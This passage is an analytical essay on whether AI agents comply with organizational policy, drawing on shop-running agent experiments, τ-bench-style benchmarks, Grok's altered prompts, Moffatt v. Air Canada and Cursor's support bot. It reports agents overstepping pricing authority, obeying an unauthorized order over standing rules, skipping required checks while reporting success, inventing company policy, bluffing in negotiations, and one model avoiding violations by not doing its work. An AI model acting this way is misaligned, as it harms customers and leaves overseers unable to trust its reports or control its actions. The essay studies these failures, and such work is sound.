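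A critic could reply that Anthropic's staff were committed to an experiment rather than to running a shop, and that they changed the rules whenever they wanted to see something new. I find this persuasive for the early months but less so for an arrangement that people leave in place and repair. To test whether the agents could form a kernel by themselves, somebody could have one agent skip the research procedure and see whether another objects without human intervention. If the objection came only when both agents ran on the same model, or only when the prompt told them to look for errors, we would know more about its cause.

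### Three lapses

Andon Labs lists discounts given against explicit instructions among its agents' common mistakes. If the instruction was in force and nobody had authorized an exception, each of these discounts was a breach. We might hold a clerk responsible for refusing a customer out of dislike, but we can't sensibly hold the agent responsible in the same way. Andon Labs wrote the instruction, knew that agents ignored it, and went on letting them set prices, so it should answer for the losses. Andon Labs found that reminding an agent of its profit goal helped, and Anthropic had some success with firmer prompts, but requiring approval before a discount takes effect would depend less on the agent and may be a better fix than rewording the rule. The instruction was still being enforced, since people kept correcting the agents, but whether a rule still guides an agent depends partly on how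 often the agent is measured to ignore it.

One of Andon Labs' agents caused a much larger loss without clearly breaking a rule. It announced a "Happy Hour" in which everything cost $1, including special orders, and agreed to sell a customer a Tesla Cybertruck at that price. By its own count, it had taken $40 for goods that would cost about $493,345. After a customer questioned the scheme, it asked Andon Labs for guidance and then cancelled orders. Andon Labs had given its agents the power to set prices, so the Happy Hour was a disastrous change to the shop's prices, but one the agent was entitled to make. Telling the agent to obey its pricing policy would not help, because the policy during the Happy Hour was to charge $1. The mistake was giving it unlimited authority over prices, and the remedy is to limit how far it can cut them without human approval. Andon Labs should also answer to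 the customers whose orders the agent cancelled.

Luna's attendance policy went almost unenforced for months while the employee kept arriving late. Luna recorded the lateness and gave warnings, so the standard of arriving on time still drew some correction, but the part of the policy about consequences had lapsed. Andon Labs revived that part by telling Luna to look up the policy, and the employee might fairly complain that they suddenly lost their job over a rule nobody had enforced for months. The formal warning that Luna first recommended would have dealt with that complaint. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) notes that Andon Labs is the staff's official employer. Since Andon Labs also reviewed the dismissal and carried it out, it should answer for the decision. It needed to make sure that Luna saw the handbook whenever somebody clocked in late; a better-written attendance policy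 wouldn't have helped.

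## Customer-service agents tested on a written policy: how steady compliance must be

When a customer talked Claudius into a discount, nobody could tell whether it would have granted the same request nine times in ten or one time in ten. Researchers can measure this by giving an agent a written policy, repeating the same request many times, and counting how often the agent complies with the policy. The best-known tests are τ-bench ("tau-bench") and its successors, from Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents.

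### A policy, a database and a pretend customer

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests AI customer-service agents in two imaginary businesses, a retailer and an airline. The agent's system prompt contains the company's policy, and the agent has tools to look up and change the company's records. A second AI model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see. In one task, the customer wants to change a basic economy flight. The airline's policy doesn't allow this, so the agent must refuse, but it can offer to cancel the booking and make a new one.

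The software blocks some mistakes, such as charging a card that isn't in the customer's profile. It doesn't block others, such as allowing a passenger too many free bags, so the agent must work out the right number from the policy. We can learn whether the agent is following the policy only from cases where the software wouldn't block a mistake, just as we learn little about whether a driver follows a seat-belt policy if her engine won't start until she buckles up.

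At the end of the conversation, a program marks the attempt as a pass or a fail by comparing the company's records with the one correct result and checking that the agent gave the customer the information she needed.

In 2024 the best model, OpenAI's gpt-4o, passed 61.2 per cent of the retail tasks and 35.2 per cent of the airline tasks. Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, which introduced the benchmark's third version in March 2026, reports that text agents that reason before answering score about 85 per cent on the older kinds of task. On a telecom test that Sierra added in 2025, the leading agents pass about 98 per cent. *PolicyBank* (2026) omits that test from its experiments because of these high scores and because it depends much less on policy than the others.

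The third version adds a bank. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) spreads the bank's rules and product details over 698 documents, and the agent learns of some of its tools only by reading these documents. An average task requires about 19 documents and nine or ten tool calls. The best agent at first passed only 25.5 per cent of the tasks. Even when the researchers gave the agents exactly the documents they needed, the best score was only 39.7 per cent, so finding the policy was not the only difficulty. Scores have since risen, and Qwen3.8 Max leads Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* with 51.3 per cent, just ahead of Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3.

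### Passing every time

An agent that passes a task once may fail it the next time, because AI models vary in what they write. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced a measure called pass^k, the chance that all of k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. Suppose an agent tries a task four times and succeeds three times. We can pick two of the four attempts in six ways, and in three of them both attempts succeeded, so our estimate of pass^2 for this task is 50 per cent. In general, if c of n attempts succeed, the estimate is

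C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n.

Programmers more often use pass@k, the chance that *at least one* of k attempts succeeds. That suits someone looking for a program that works, because she can discard the failed attempts, but a customer can't discard an attempt in which the agent wrongly refuses her a refund.

If attempts are independent and each has the same chance p of success, the chance that all k succeed is p^k. An agent that succeeds 90 per cent of the time has only about a 43 per cent chance of getting through eight attempts without a failure. At 99 per cent, the chance is about 92 per cent. Even a 99 per cent success rate may not be enough for a large business, because a company that handles 1,000 cases a day would still breach its policy about ten times a day.

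Real agents fail less evenly than this. If every retail task had been equally hard for gpt-4o, its 61.2 per cent pass rate on single attempts would have given a pass^8 of about 2 per cent. Its actual pass^8 was just under 25 per cent, because it passed some tasks nearly every time and failed others nearly every time. The banking results show the same pattern. One agent passed 24.7 per cent of single attempts and 13.4 per cent of sets of four attempts, where equal difficulty would have given about 0.4 per cent for the sets.

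If the ten daily breaches are scattered over all sorts of cases, they look like slips. But if all ten concern joint accounts, and the agent gets nearly every joint account wrong, the written policy isn't guiding what the bank does with joint accounts. The compliance rate could be 99 per cent in both cases, so it matters a great deal whether the breaches follow a pattern.

### Failed tasks and broken rules

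Passing a task is different from complying with a policy, though we have treated them as the same so far. Yao and colleagues examined one attempt by gpt-4o at each of the 115 retail tasks. It failed 40, four of them because of faults in the customer's instructions. Of the other 36 failures, a little over half involved wrong details or wrong information, such as choosing the wrong lamp from the stock. In another 19 per cent, the agent left part of the job undone. Only a quarter, about nine cases, came from failing to understand or follow the company's rules. In one of these, the policy allowed a single exchange per order, and the agent exchanged one item before asking about the second.

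The test itself can also be wrong. Princeton's *Benchmark*, a page about the original airline tasks, reports known problems in 24 of the 50, including incorrect answer keys and contradictions with the policy. An agent could follow the policy perfectly and still fail one of these. Princeton's *Safety on τ-bench (airline, clean)* leaves those tasks out and scores compliance separately. One agent there rarely breaks a rule, scoring 0.99 for compliance, although it completes only 78.5 per cent of its tasks. Another completes 72.3 per cent and scores 0.86.

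An agent can also pass a task while breaching the policy. The retailer's agent must get the customer's confirmation before it records a return. If it skips this step and the customer did want the return, the records are still correct and the attempt passes. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) looks for breaches of procedure in attempts with perfect scores on the second version of the test. In 128 of 140 attempts by Claude, the agent wrote to the customer and used a tool in the same message, which its instructions forbade. In a few others, the agent did arithmetic itself instead of using the calculator as required. Most customers wouldn't care about either breach, but a bank might care very much if the agent skipped confirming a transfer.

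### Why an agent departs from its policy

Even a clear departure from a policy can have several causes, and some are better evidence than others that the policy has failed to guide the agent.

Sometimes the agent can't comply. For example, it can't follow a rule against sending out confidential files if it has no way to know which files are confidential. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) tests agents that lack such facts. Without the company's rules in their prompts, they violated policy in 286 of 300 risky cases. With the rules but still without the facts, they did so in 122. The higher figure mainly reflects the missing rules. The agents might have stopped to ask instead in the 122 cases, but we can't assume they knew they were breaking a rule.

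An agent can also get the policy wrong by not reading the relevant part or by misapplying what it read. *CHI-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on administrative work in health care, gives them an operations handbook and separates these two errors by recording how much of the relevant policy they open. When agents failed by not complying with policy, they had opened on average only 18.5 per cent of the relevant policies, compared with 66.4 per cent when they failed by making up something that contradicted the handbook. A clearer handbook won't help agents that never open it, as Andon Labs found with Luna.

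In other cases, the policy conflicts with something else the agent has been told. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026) describes a company rule that nobody may start dismissing an employee without written authorization from one of two named people. The agent then finds a message in its inbox from a vice-president, who is not one of the two, ordering it to terminate someone immediately. It should hold the order and refer it upwards, but agents tend to follow a plausible order like this instead of the rule. This failure suggests that the agent gives more weight to whoever is asking now than to the standing policy, when a policy is meant to have nearly the opposite effect.

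*Unfinished-Bench* (2026) reports that twelve models broke 4.7 per cent of the rules stated by the user, on average, but 32.2 per cent of the rules that appeared in documents. In a condition designed to make the agents more persistent, these rates rose to 8.5 and 43.6 per cent. The models varied widely. Without added persistence, six broke the documents' rules at least half the time, and the other six did so at most 6.2 per cent of the time. One model kept its violations down partly by not doing its work, so its violation rate overstates how well it complies.

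The remaining possibility is disregard. The agents in *HANDBOOK.md* often carried out a check that a rule required and then acted against its result, although they had found every fact they needed. Of the failures in these tests, this is the closest to the driver who notices her loose belt and drives on. But it may not be deliberate, because an agent may see both the rule and the result of the check and fail to connect them.

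Habit can also lead an agent to break a rule. In an example from *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026), an agent correctly sends out two unrestricted email addresses, then sends a restricted one as well. It refuses the same request if it has just answered two questions about room numbers instead. The agent can evidently apply the rule, but it seems to have repeated what it had just been doing, and its earlier compliance made the breach more likely. A long run of correct decisions is therefore weaker evidence of a policy than it looks if all the decisions were of the same kind.

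### When several agents share the work

Most of these tests involve one agent, but a business may divide the work among several. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied 1,642 records of work by seven systems of cooperating AI agents. They classified the failures using categories they had developed with six expert annotators. Disobeying the task specification made up 11.8 per cent of the failures, and disobeying a role specification 1.5 per cent. These figures are shares of failures, so they don't measure how often agents disobeyed across all attempts.

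The low second figure does not by itself show that role specifications guide agents well. An agent whose specification reads only "You are the reviewer" can hardly be caught breaching it, just as Gulf could hardly breach a policy of increasing its profits. Cemri and colleagues also trace failures to how people designed the systems and wrote the prompts, and such failures may not be breaches by any agent.

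An organization can breach its policy even when none of its agents does. Suppose the kitchenware shop requires the manager's approval for refunds above £100. One agent refunds £60 for a pan, and another refunds £60 for a casserole dish from the same order. Each has stayed within its limit, but the customer has received £120 without the manager's approval. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) is about cases like this, in which every step passes its own check but the whole process violates the policy. Retraining the agents would not help, so the shop needs to check the total refunded on each order.

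Rates measured for single agents also leave out cases where many agents act together outside their instructions, as in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026.

### Does a policy need a minimum compliance rate?

A high rate of compliance, say 95 per cent, may be necessary for a policy to count as an agent's intention, but it isn't sufficient, since the agent may do what the policy requires for other reasons.

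Yao and colleagues tested this by deleting the policy from the system prompt. On the retail tasks, gpt-4o's score fell only from 61.2 to 56.8 per cent. The retailer's rules are close to common sense, so the agent would mostly have done the same things anyway. On the airline tasks, where the rules are more arbitrary, the score fell from 33.2 to 10.8 per cent. Although the agent scored much lower on the airline tasks even with the policy, the larger drop there is better evidence that the policy was guiding it. The older gpt-3.5-turbo scored 10.8 per cent with the airline's policy and 9.6 per cent without it, so the policy made almost no difference. French's account of Gulf relied on the same distinction between an act that is merely consistent with a policy and one that implements it, and here an experiment can tell the two apart.

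Adding a policy can even make a model violate it more often. *SOCpilot* (2026) gave two models 200 computer-security incidents, with and without the policy in the prompt. With the policy, gpt-5.2 committed slightly fewer violations and claude-sonnet-4-6 committed many more. The policy clearly affected the second model's behavior, but didn't control it the way a policy is supposed to.

The driver's policy had to control her conduct normally, and an agent that applies a rule one time in ten doesn't meet that condition. But no single minimum rate works for all policies, because the rate we should expect depends on how hard the rule is to apply. An airline employee who gets nine out of ten baggage charges right under a complicated tariff may be following it conscientiously, while one who checks nine out of ten passports has probably stopped bothering with some of them.

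An organization's response to a lapse also matters. τ-bench starts afresh with each attempt, so the agent can't notice an earlier mistake, and nobody at the simulated airline can complain about it. Suppose one bank handles 1,000 cases a day and complies with its policy in 99 per cent of them. Its staff find most of the ten breaches, repay the customers and look for the cause. A second bank with the same caseload complies in 99.5 per cent but never investigates its five breaches, even when customers write in. The first bank has the better claim to intend what its policy requires, although it breaches the policy twice as often.

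The breaches are hard to find, though. If an employee at the first bank checks 50 random cases a day, she will find no breach on about six days in ten. She also can't rely on what the agent tells her. *HANDBOOK.md* found that the agents' own reports were the least reliable part of the record, and that agents sometimes skipped a check and carried on as if it had succeeded.

Asking an agent about its policies in advance doesn't work much better. In *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026), GPT-4.1 stated that it would always refuse requests about burglary. It then gave advice to someone who wanted to take part of a neighbour's yard and convince him that it wasn't his. (Taking land by deception isn't obviously burglary, so some of this inconsistency may come from how the researchers classified the request.)

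Correcting an agent's mistakes can't make up for every failure to comply. If an agent ignores a rule in half of its cases and employees reverse every wrong decision, the bank may still have the policy, but only because of its employees. If they can no longer keep up, the policy will remain in writing but no longer govern what the bank does. Some breaches can't be reversed at all. A bank that let its agent leak customers' addresses, planning to apologize promptly afterwards, would not be taking its privacy policy seriously.

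A policy needs some minimum rate of compliance, but the concept of intention doesn't determine what that rate is. The agent has to comply often enough that the people around it can find and repair its breaches. That may mean 95 per cent in a small shop where the owner reads every message, and far more than 99 per cent at a bank, or wherever a single breach does lasting damage.

### A test for intentionality

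Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose a more general measurement. They want to know how far an AI system behaves like something with intentions, without asking whether it is conscious or could bear legal responsibility. Their Functional Intentionality Test scores a system from 0 to 4 on each of five dimensions:

- purpose, or acting towards a stable objective
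- foresight, or anticipating consequences
- volition, or starting things on its own initiative, beyond what a prompt asks for
- temporal commitment, or keeping to a plan over time and through interruptions
- coherence, or choosing means that fit its ends.

The overall score is the average of the five. A system scoring below 1 is at level 0, and levels 1, 2 and 3 begin at scores of 1, 2 and 3. Level 4 begins at 3.6, or 18 of the 20 possible points. Chiappetta and Mahari imagine a system that drafts contracts, revises them unprompted and keeps its aims from one draft to the next. They give it about 3.0, which puts it at level 3, and suggest that a lawyer approve its important clauses. They think people should supervise a system more closely as its score rises, and that designers can lower the score by restricting its memory, planning or tools.

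They present this as a proposal, and nobody has yet validated it. The thresholds are provisional, human raters may disagree about the scores, and a system might behave differently under evaluation than at work.

Averaging the scores creates a further problem when the test is used on policies. Suppose one banking agent applies the bank's rules patiently and never does anything on its own initiative. It gets 3 for purpose, 2 for foresight, 0 for volition, and 4 each for commitment and coherence. Another agent improvises and keeps dropping its plans. It gets 3, 2, 4, 1 and 3, in the same order. Both average 2.6, so both are at level 2. But on the planning theory, the first agent is a much better candidate for having taken up the bank's policy, and its average is this low only because it sticks to its instructions.

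Chiappetta and Mahari could reply that we should look at the five scores separately, as they recommend when designers are choosing safeguards. Counting volition also makes sense for their purpose, because an agent that improvises needs closer watching. But the test rates a system's general tendencies, and a system could be very good at keeping to long plans while ignoring a particular rule about refunds. A better way to find out whether it follows that rule is to delete the rule from the prompt, as Yao and colleagues did with whole policies, and see what changes.

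The test also rates only the AI system, but the bank's policy depends partly on the employees who review the agent's decisions. An evaluator who wanted to score the bank could plant a wrongly refused refund among the day's cases and check whether anyone corrected it.

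## Grok's altered prompt and an airline chatbot's refund rule: who can set policy

Researchers who test whether an agent follows a company's policy write the policy themselves, so there is no doubt about what it is. Real companies sometimes dispute what their policy is. In 2025, Elon Musk's AI company xAI twice disowned instructions that its chatbot Grok had been following on the social network X. An airline and a software company also denied that rules their chatbots had given customers were company policy.

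A text might count as an organization's policy because someone with the authority to adopt it did so, because the organization published it, because people or machines use it to make decisions, or because the organization accepts it afterwards. The refund card in the kitchenware shop meets all four conditions, but most of the texts in these cases meet only some.

### An edit that bypassed review

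On 14 May 2025, Grok began answering unrelated questions with claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa. One user had only asked how many times HBO had renamed its streaming service, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. The next evening, xAI announced that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt at about 3.15 a.m. on the 14th. The company said the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and "violated xAI's internal policies and core values", according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says 'Unauthorized Modification' Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy*. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI also admitted the change had bypassed its review process for prompts. xAI restored the earlier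 prompt and promised to publish Grok's prompts, stop employees from editing them without review, and monitor Grok around the clock.

If xAI's account is true, the new text controlled Grok's replies without being company policy. Suppose a shop gives refunds for thirty days, but a prankster replaces the card by the till with one that offers them for a year, and a new clerk follows it all morning. The clerk is doing her job properly, but the shop's policy hasn't changed. Grok likewise seems to have followed its instructions, while whoever edited the prompt broke the rule requiring review. Making Grok more obedient would only have made it follow the edit more closely, so xAI was right to focus on who could change the prompt.

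Bratman would call xAI's review process a rule of procedure. Because of this rule, an employee who was able to edit the prompt could still lack the authority to, just as the chair of the university's committee could type a new weight into the admissions spreadsheet without changing the policy.

xAI's statement did not identify the person responsible. Gizmodo guessed that it was Musk, but acknowledged having no proof. A later CNN report, Gold's *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*, says the company blamed a "rogue employee". It matters who it was, because "unauthorized" means different things for different people. The owner of a small shop can usually change its policy just by replacing the card. A company can instead require review even for its owner's edits, but we should believe that it has such a rule only if somebody would reverse an edit he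 made without review. If nobody would dare, the rule applies only to employees.

This was the second such edit in about three months. In February, Grok had briefly ignored sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and an xAI co-founder blamed an employee for making an unapproved change. The two edits suggest that xAI was at least slow to enforce its review rule. Its promise of further checks is some evidence that it still treated the rule as a standard.

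Restoring an old prompt doesn't necessarily restore the old behavior. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that tests in April found that Grok still didn't repeat its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, though xAI said the prompt was unchanged. The company may have been influencing Grok in other ways, such as further training. A company that withdraws an instruction but deliberately keeps its effects still has the same policy.

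### Old instructions back in use

On 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". That weekend the company added an instruction to Grok's public system prompt to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as they were well substantiated. By 8 July, Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed the instruction the same day, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), and switched off Grok's replies on X that afternoon.

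But when xAI apologized on the night of 11 July, it blamed other instructions. *Groks instructies*, a Dutch web page, reproduces the statement. xAI said that at about 11 p.m. on 7 July, an update to code outside the language model had caused an "unintended action" that gave Grok an additional set of "deprecated" instructions, meaning ones that developers had marked as no longer for use. They were active for 16 hours.

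xAI's staff looked for the lines responsible by running ablations, which means removing parts of a system to see what changes. They blamed three. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep the post engaging. xAI said that these lines had led Grok to ignore its "core values" in order to engage users, and to reinforce hate speech already in a thread. Yao and colleagues used the same method when they deleted the airline's policy from an agent's prompt. It can show which text was guiding Grok, but it can't show whether anyone at xAI had authorized that text.

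In May, xAI complained that someone had changed the prompt without authority. In July, it said that a software update had accidentally restored offending lines it had already retired. It didn't claim that whoever wrote them had lacked authority. Suppose the shop's owner shortens her refund period to 14 days and puts the old card in a drawer, and a decorator finds it and hangs it up again. The clerks then apply a rule that was the shop's policy last year, though nobody has decided to bring it back.

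The two incidents also differ in what xAI objected to. In May, it rejected the instruction itself. In the other incident, it mainly rejected what an instruction to match the tone of a post led to when the post was antisemitic. The same instruction is harmless when the post is a joke about cats. An organization can adopt an instruction without intending everything that follows from it. xAI removed the lines and tested Grok on the posts that had caused the trouble before restarting the replies. This is good evidence that it didn't intend Grok to praise Hitler, though it leaves open what else it intended.

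The public line about political incorrectness is harder to disown, because xAI added it deliberately and published it. The company removed the line on 8 July but then gave its next model, Grok 4, a similar permission, as The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* reports. xAI evidently wanted Grok to make well-supported claims that some people would find offensive.

It is unclear how much this line contributed to the antisemitic posts. It had been in the prompt since about 6 July, and the worst posts appeared after the update on the night of the 7th, which fits xAI's explanation. But xAI itself ran the tests that identified the old instructions as the cause, and both the line and those instructions may have contributed.

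*The New York Times* repeatedly tested Grok on political questions. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that by 11 July, xAI's updates had pushed its answers to the right on more than half of the questions, although Grok still leaned left on issues such as abortion. On Bant's account of systems, a series of edits in one direction is evidence of a general aim, even if some of the results were unwelcome.

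### A refund rule from a chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver on Air Canada's website. The airline offered reduced bereavement fares, so Moffatt asked its chatbot about them. The chatbot answered that a passenger who had "already travelled" could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's date of issue. The answer linked to a bereavement travel page where Air Canada said that the policy didn't cover requests made after a trip.

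Moffatt bought full-price tickets both ways and applied for a partial refund within a week. After months of emails, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. But the employee also pointed out the link to the correct page, and the airline didn't pay the refund.

Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He answered that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and Air Canada was responsible for all the information on it, whether it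 came from a chatbot or a static page. He added that the airline hadn't explained why customers should trust the page more than the chatbot, or check one against the other.

Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees. (Two additions in the decision are each out by $10, so the damages seem to be $20 too low.)

Air Canada's website gave two conflicting rules, so we can't tell what its policy was from the website alone. Its employees' conduct is better evidence. They told Moffatt that the airline didn't accept late applications, and they treated the chatbot's wording as a mistake. Since nobody entitled to set the airline's fares seems to have adopted the chatbot's 90-day rule, the airline's policy was the one on its web page.

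The chatbot misreported this policy but did not breach it. It was in the position of Anscombe's detective, who has to correct his list when it doesn't match the shopper's basket. The employees who refused the refund were applying the policy correctly, so retraining them would have been pointless. If they had paid every late claim for a year, and their managers had budgeted for it, the 90-day rule would have become the airline's policy, and the page would have needed correcting.

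### A login rule that nobody adopted

In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI tool for writing software, found that it logged them out when they switched between devices. Some asked customer support, where an AI bot called "Sam" answered with a policy it had made up. Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, reports that Sam replied by email that this was "expected behavior" under a new login policy. One email, which eWeek quotes, described "one device per subscription" as a core security feature.

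Users complained on Reddit, and some said they were cancelling their subscriptions. About three hours later, a company representative replied that there was no such policy and that users were "free to use Cursor on multiple machines". According to CX Today's *A Contact Center Chatbot Invents Company Policies, Now Customers Want Out*, the representative added that Cursor had recently changed its login session security and was investigating whether this had caused the problem.

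Cursor's users had better evidence for the false policy than Moffatt had. Air Canada's own page contradicted its chatbot, whereas Cursor's software was behaving just as Sam described. The logouts were consistent with a one-device rule but didn't implement one, because nobody had set up the software to enforce such a rule. A customer who had read about Bant's model might still have felt quite sure that the company was trying to sell extra subscriptions.

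The company treated the logouts as a fault and looked for the cause, whereas a company with a one-device policy would have worried more about customers who managed to stay logged in on two machines.

If Cursor's managers had kept the logouts because frustrated customers were buying second subscriptions, much as the shop's owner kept her gift-wrapping charge, they would have adopted Sam's rule, but only from then on. Their decision wouldn't show that they had intended the rule when Sam wrote the email. A company that ratifies an unauthorized deal is generally bound by law as if it had authorized the deal from the start, but ratifying the deal doesn't change what the company intended earlier.

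### Announcing a policy and deciding it

The table compares the texts on the four possible marks of a policy.

| Text | Adopted by someone entitled | Published | Used in decisions | Accepted afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's May edit | No, according to xAI | No | Yes | No |
| Grok's old instructions in July | Once, but since withdrawn | Unclear | Yes | No |
| Grok's line on political incorrectness | Apparently | Yes | Yes | Removed, then a similar line for Grok 4 |
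| Air Canada's web page | Apparently | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Air Canada chatbot's 90-day rule | No | Yes | No | No |
| Cursor's one-device rule | No | Yes, by email | No | No |

Publication alone is the weakest sign of a policy. Air Canada and Cursor had given their chatbots the job of telling customers about company rules, which doesn't include making rules. A hotel receptionist can likewise tell guests when breakfast ends, but if she says eleven instead of ten by mistake, the kitchen will still close at ten.

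Whether a person or an AI agent can set policy depends on what the organization's rules allow. Andon Labs had let an agent set its shop's prices, so the agent changed them when it announced a $1 Happy Hour. Cursor hadn't given Sam the power to set login rules, so the one-device rule wasn't a policy. If Cursor had done so, however unwisely, the rule would have been a policy even though a machine announced it.

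Use in decisions is a better sign that a rule is policy than publication is, but the May edit shows that use isn't enough either. Grok applied the new instruction to one question after another, and xAI reversed the edit when it found out. If the company had known about the edit and left it in place for a year, we would rightly stop believing it was unauthorized. People who are entitled to change a rule can adopt it by knowingly leaving it in place. An official custom can become a city's policy in the same way, without a vote.

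Adoption by someone entitled to set policy is the only mark that can create a policy before anyone has applied it, as the shop's owner did before her first sale. It can still be hard to tell when somebody has adopted a policy, particularly if the person in charge talks a lot in public. xAI discovered in July 2025 that when users asked Grok 4 what it thought, the model searched for what xAI or Musk had said, to align itself with the company. Willison (2025) quotes the line that xAI added to stop this, which told Grok to base its answers on its own analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk or the company. Grok 4 had been treating Musk's opinions as guidance on what to say, but a post by Musk doesn't become company policy just because he runs the company. The same was true of the remark by Gulf's chairman about the uranium market.

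### Why the tribunal didn't ask about intention

Moffatt won without proving that Air Canada intended to give refunds after travel, and couldn't have proved it, because the airline intended not to give them. Rivers treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this caused a loss. None of these conditions depends on what the airline intended. Air Canada was negligent because it didn't take reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate.

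Moffatt could have recovered the same loss whether a manager at Air Canada wrote the 90-day sentence as a trick to sell full-price tickets, somebody copied it from an old policy by mistake, or the chatbot made it up and nobody at the airline had ever seen it. The airline's intentions would be very different in each case, but the last two would only require that it had been careless. The airline gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. Proof of a trick might support a further claim for fraud, but Moffatt didn't need that claim to recover the loss.

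The damages also show that an organization can be liable for a statement without having the policy it describes. Rivers awarded Moffatt roughly what the 90-day rule would have provided if it had been real. The award was meant to put Moffatt in the position they would have been in without the misleading statement, and Rivers didn't order Air Canada to adopt the rule. Once the airline had corrected its chatbot, the next passenger who applied after a trip could not have used Moffatt's case to demand a refund.

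The judges in the hotel case asked whether the purchasing agent had acted within the scope of his employment. Rivers didn't need to ask that about the chatbot, because he treated its words as information on Air Canada's website and therefore as Air Canada's own statement.

### Treating AI conduct as intentional

Some legal questions do depend on intent. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) propose that courts treat an AI system's actions as intentional for particular legal purposes, without deciding whether it has a mind. They see legal intent as a tool that in contract law helps decide whether an exchange creates an obligation, in criminal law helps measure blame, and in tort law can trigger broader liability.

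Gervais and Nay argue that the law has never required direct access to anyone's thoughts. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a 1954 case from Virginia, a man claimed he was joking when he agreed to sell his farm. The judges enforced the sale because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed that he was serious. US statutes on electronic contracts already let software form a binding agreement that no human reviews, and Gervais and Nay say the decision to deploy the software supplies the necessary intent.

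Their proposal would make whoever deploys an AI system responsible for its conduct, without making the system a legal person. A company that gives a system more freedom takes on more risk, much as an employer does by giving an employee wider duties. If the company presents the system as able to make deals, and a customer reasonably relies on that, the company can't escape responsibility by saying that "the AI went too far". On this approach, a passenger who bought a ticket because a chatbot promised a refund might hold the airline to that promise under contract law, even if nobody had authorized the chatbot to make it.

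Gervais and Nay also suggest that a broad system prompt could define the range of tasks for which a company must answer. The May edit to Grok shows a problem with this, because someone without authority may have written part of the prompt. Customers usually can't see the prompt or the records of who approved it. When a customer has relied on the system, it would be fairer to look at what the company led outsiders to expect.

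To support the proposal, Gervais and Nay report two experiments on signs that courts use to infer intent. In the first, an AI agent had to build a small server program while the test environment introduced faults such as missing software and corrupted settings. In 50 trials it never switched to a different goal, even when it gave up. In the second, pairs of agents negotiated 100 software licences and reached agreement every time. The agents often bluffed, for example by inventing budget limits, though their instructions hadn't suggested this.

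The results warrant some caution because another AI system, Claude Code, built and ran the experiments and did the initial evaluation with little human guidance. Like the Functional Intentionality Test, the experiments also measure general tendencies, so they can't show that an agent has adopted any particular policy.

In a 2024 article, Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin instead describe AI programs as risky agents that have no intentions, and point out that the law can hold such agents to a standard of reasonable behavior. *Moffatt* seems to support them, because Rivers asked whether the airline had been careful, and discussing what the chatbot intended would only have confused matters. One could object to Gervais and Nay that courts should handle other cases the same way and stop looking for a substitute for intent.

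Gervais and Nay can reply that in some disputes, whether the company took care is the wrong question. Suppose an airline has tested its chatbot thoroughly, but the chatbot still promises a passenger a refund if she buys a ticket today, and she buys one. The airline wasn't negligent, so a claim like Moffatt's would fail, but she paid for a ticket that came with a promise. A court applying contract law can ask whether a reasonable customer would have taken the chatbot's words as a commitment, just as the judges asked what Zehmer's words conveyed. Ayres and Balkin might accept this answer, since they also list ascribing intentions as one of the law's two basic strategies for dealing with things that lack them.

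The reply is convincing for contracts, where outward conduct has always mattered more than private thoughts. It is much less convincing for crimes, because punishment is supposed to depend on real blame. Gervais and Nay accept this and reject attributing criminal intent to an AI system. They would ask whether the people who deployed it knew of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and went ahead anyway. For Grok's posts in July, that would mean finding out what xAI's managers knew about the instructions before the update and what they learned in the 16 hours after it.
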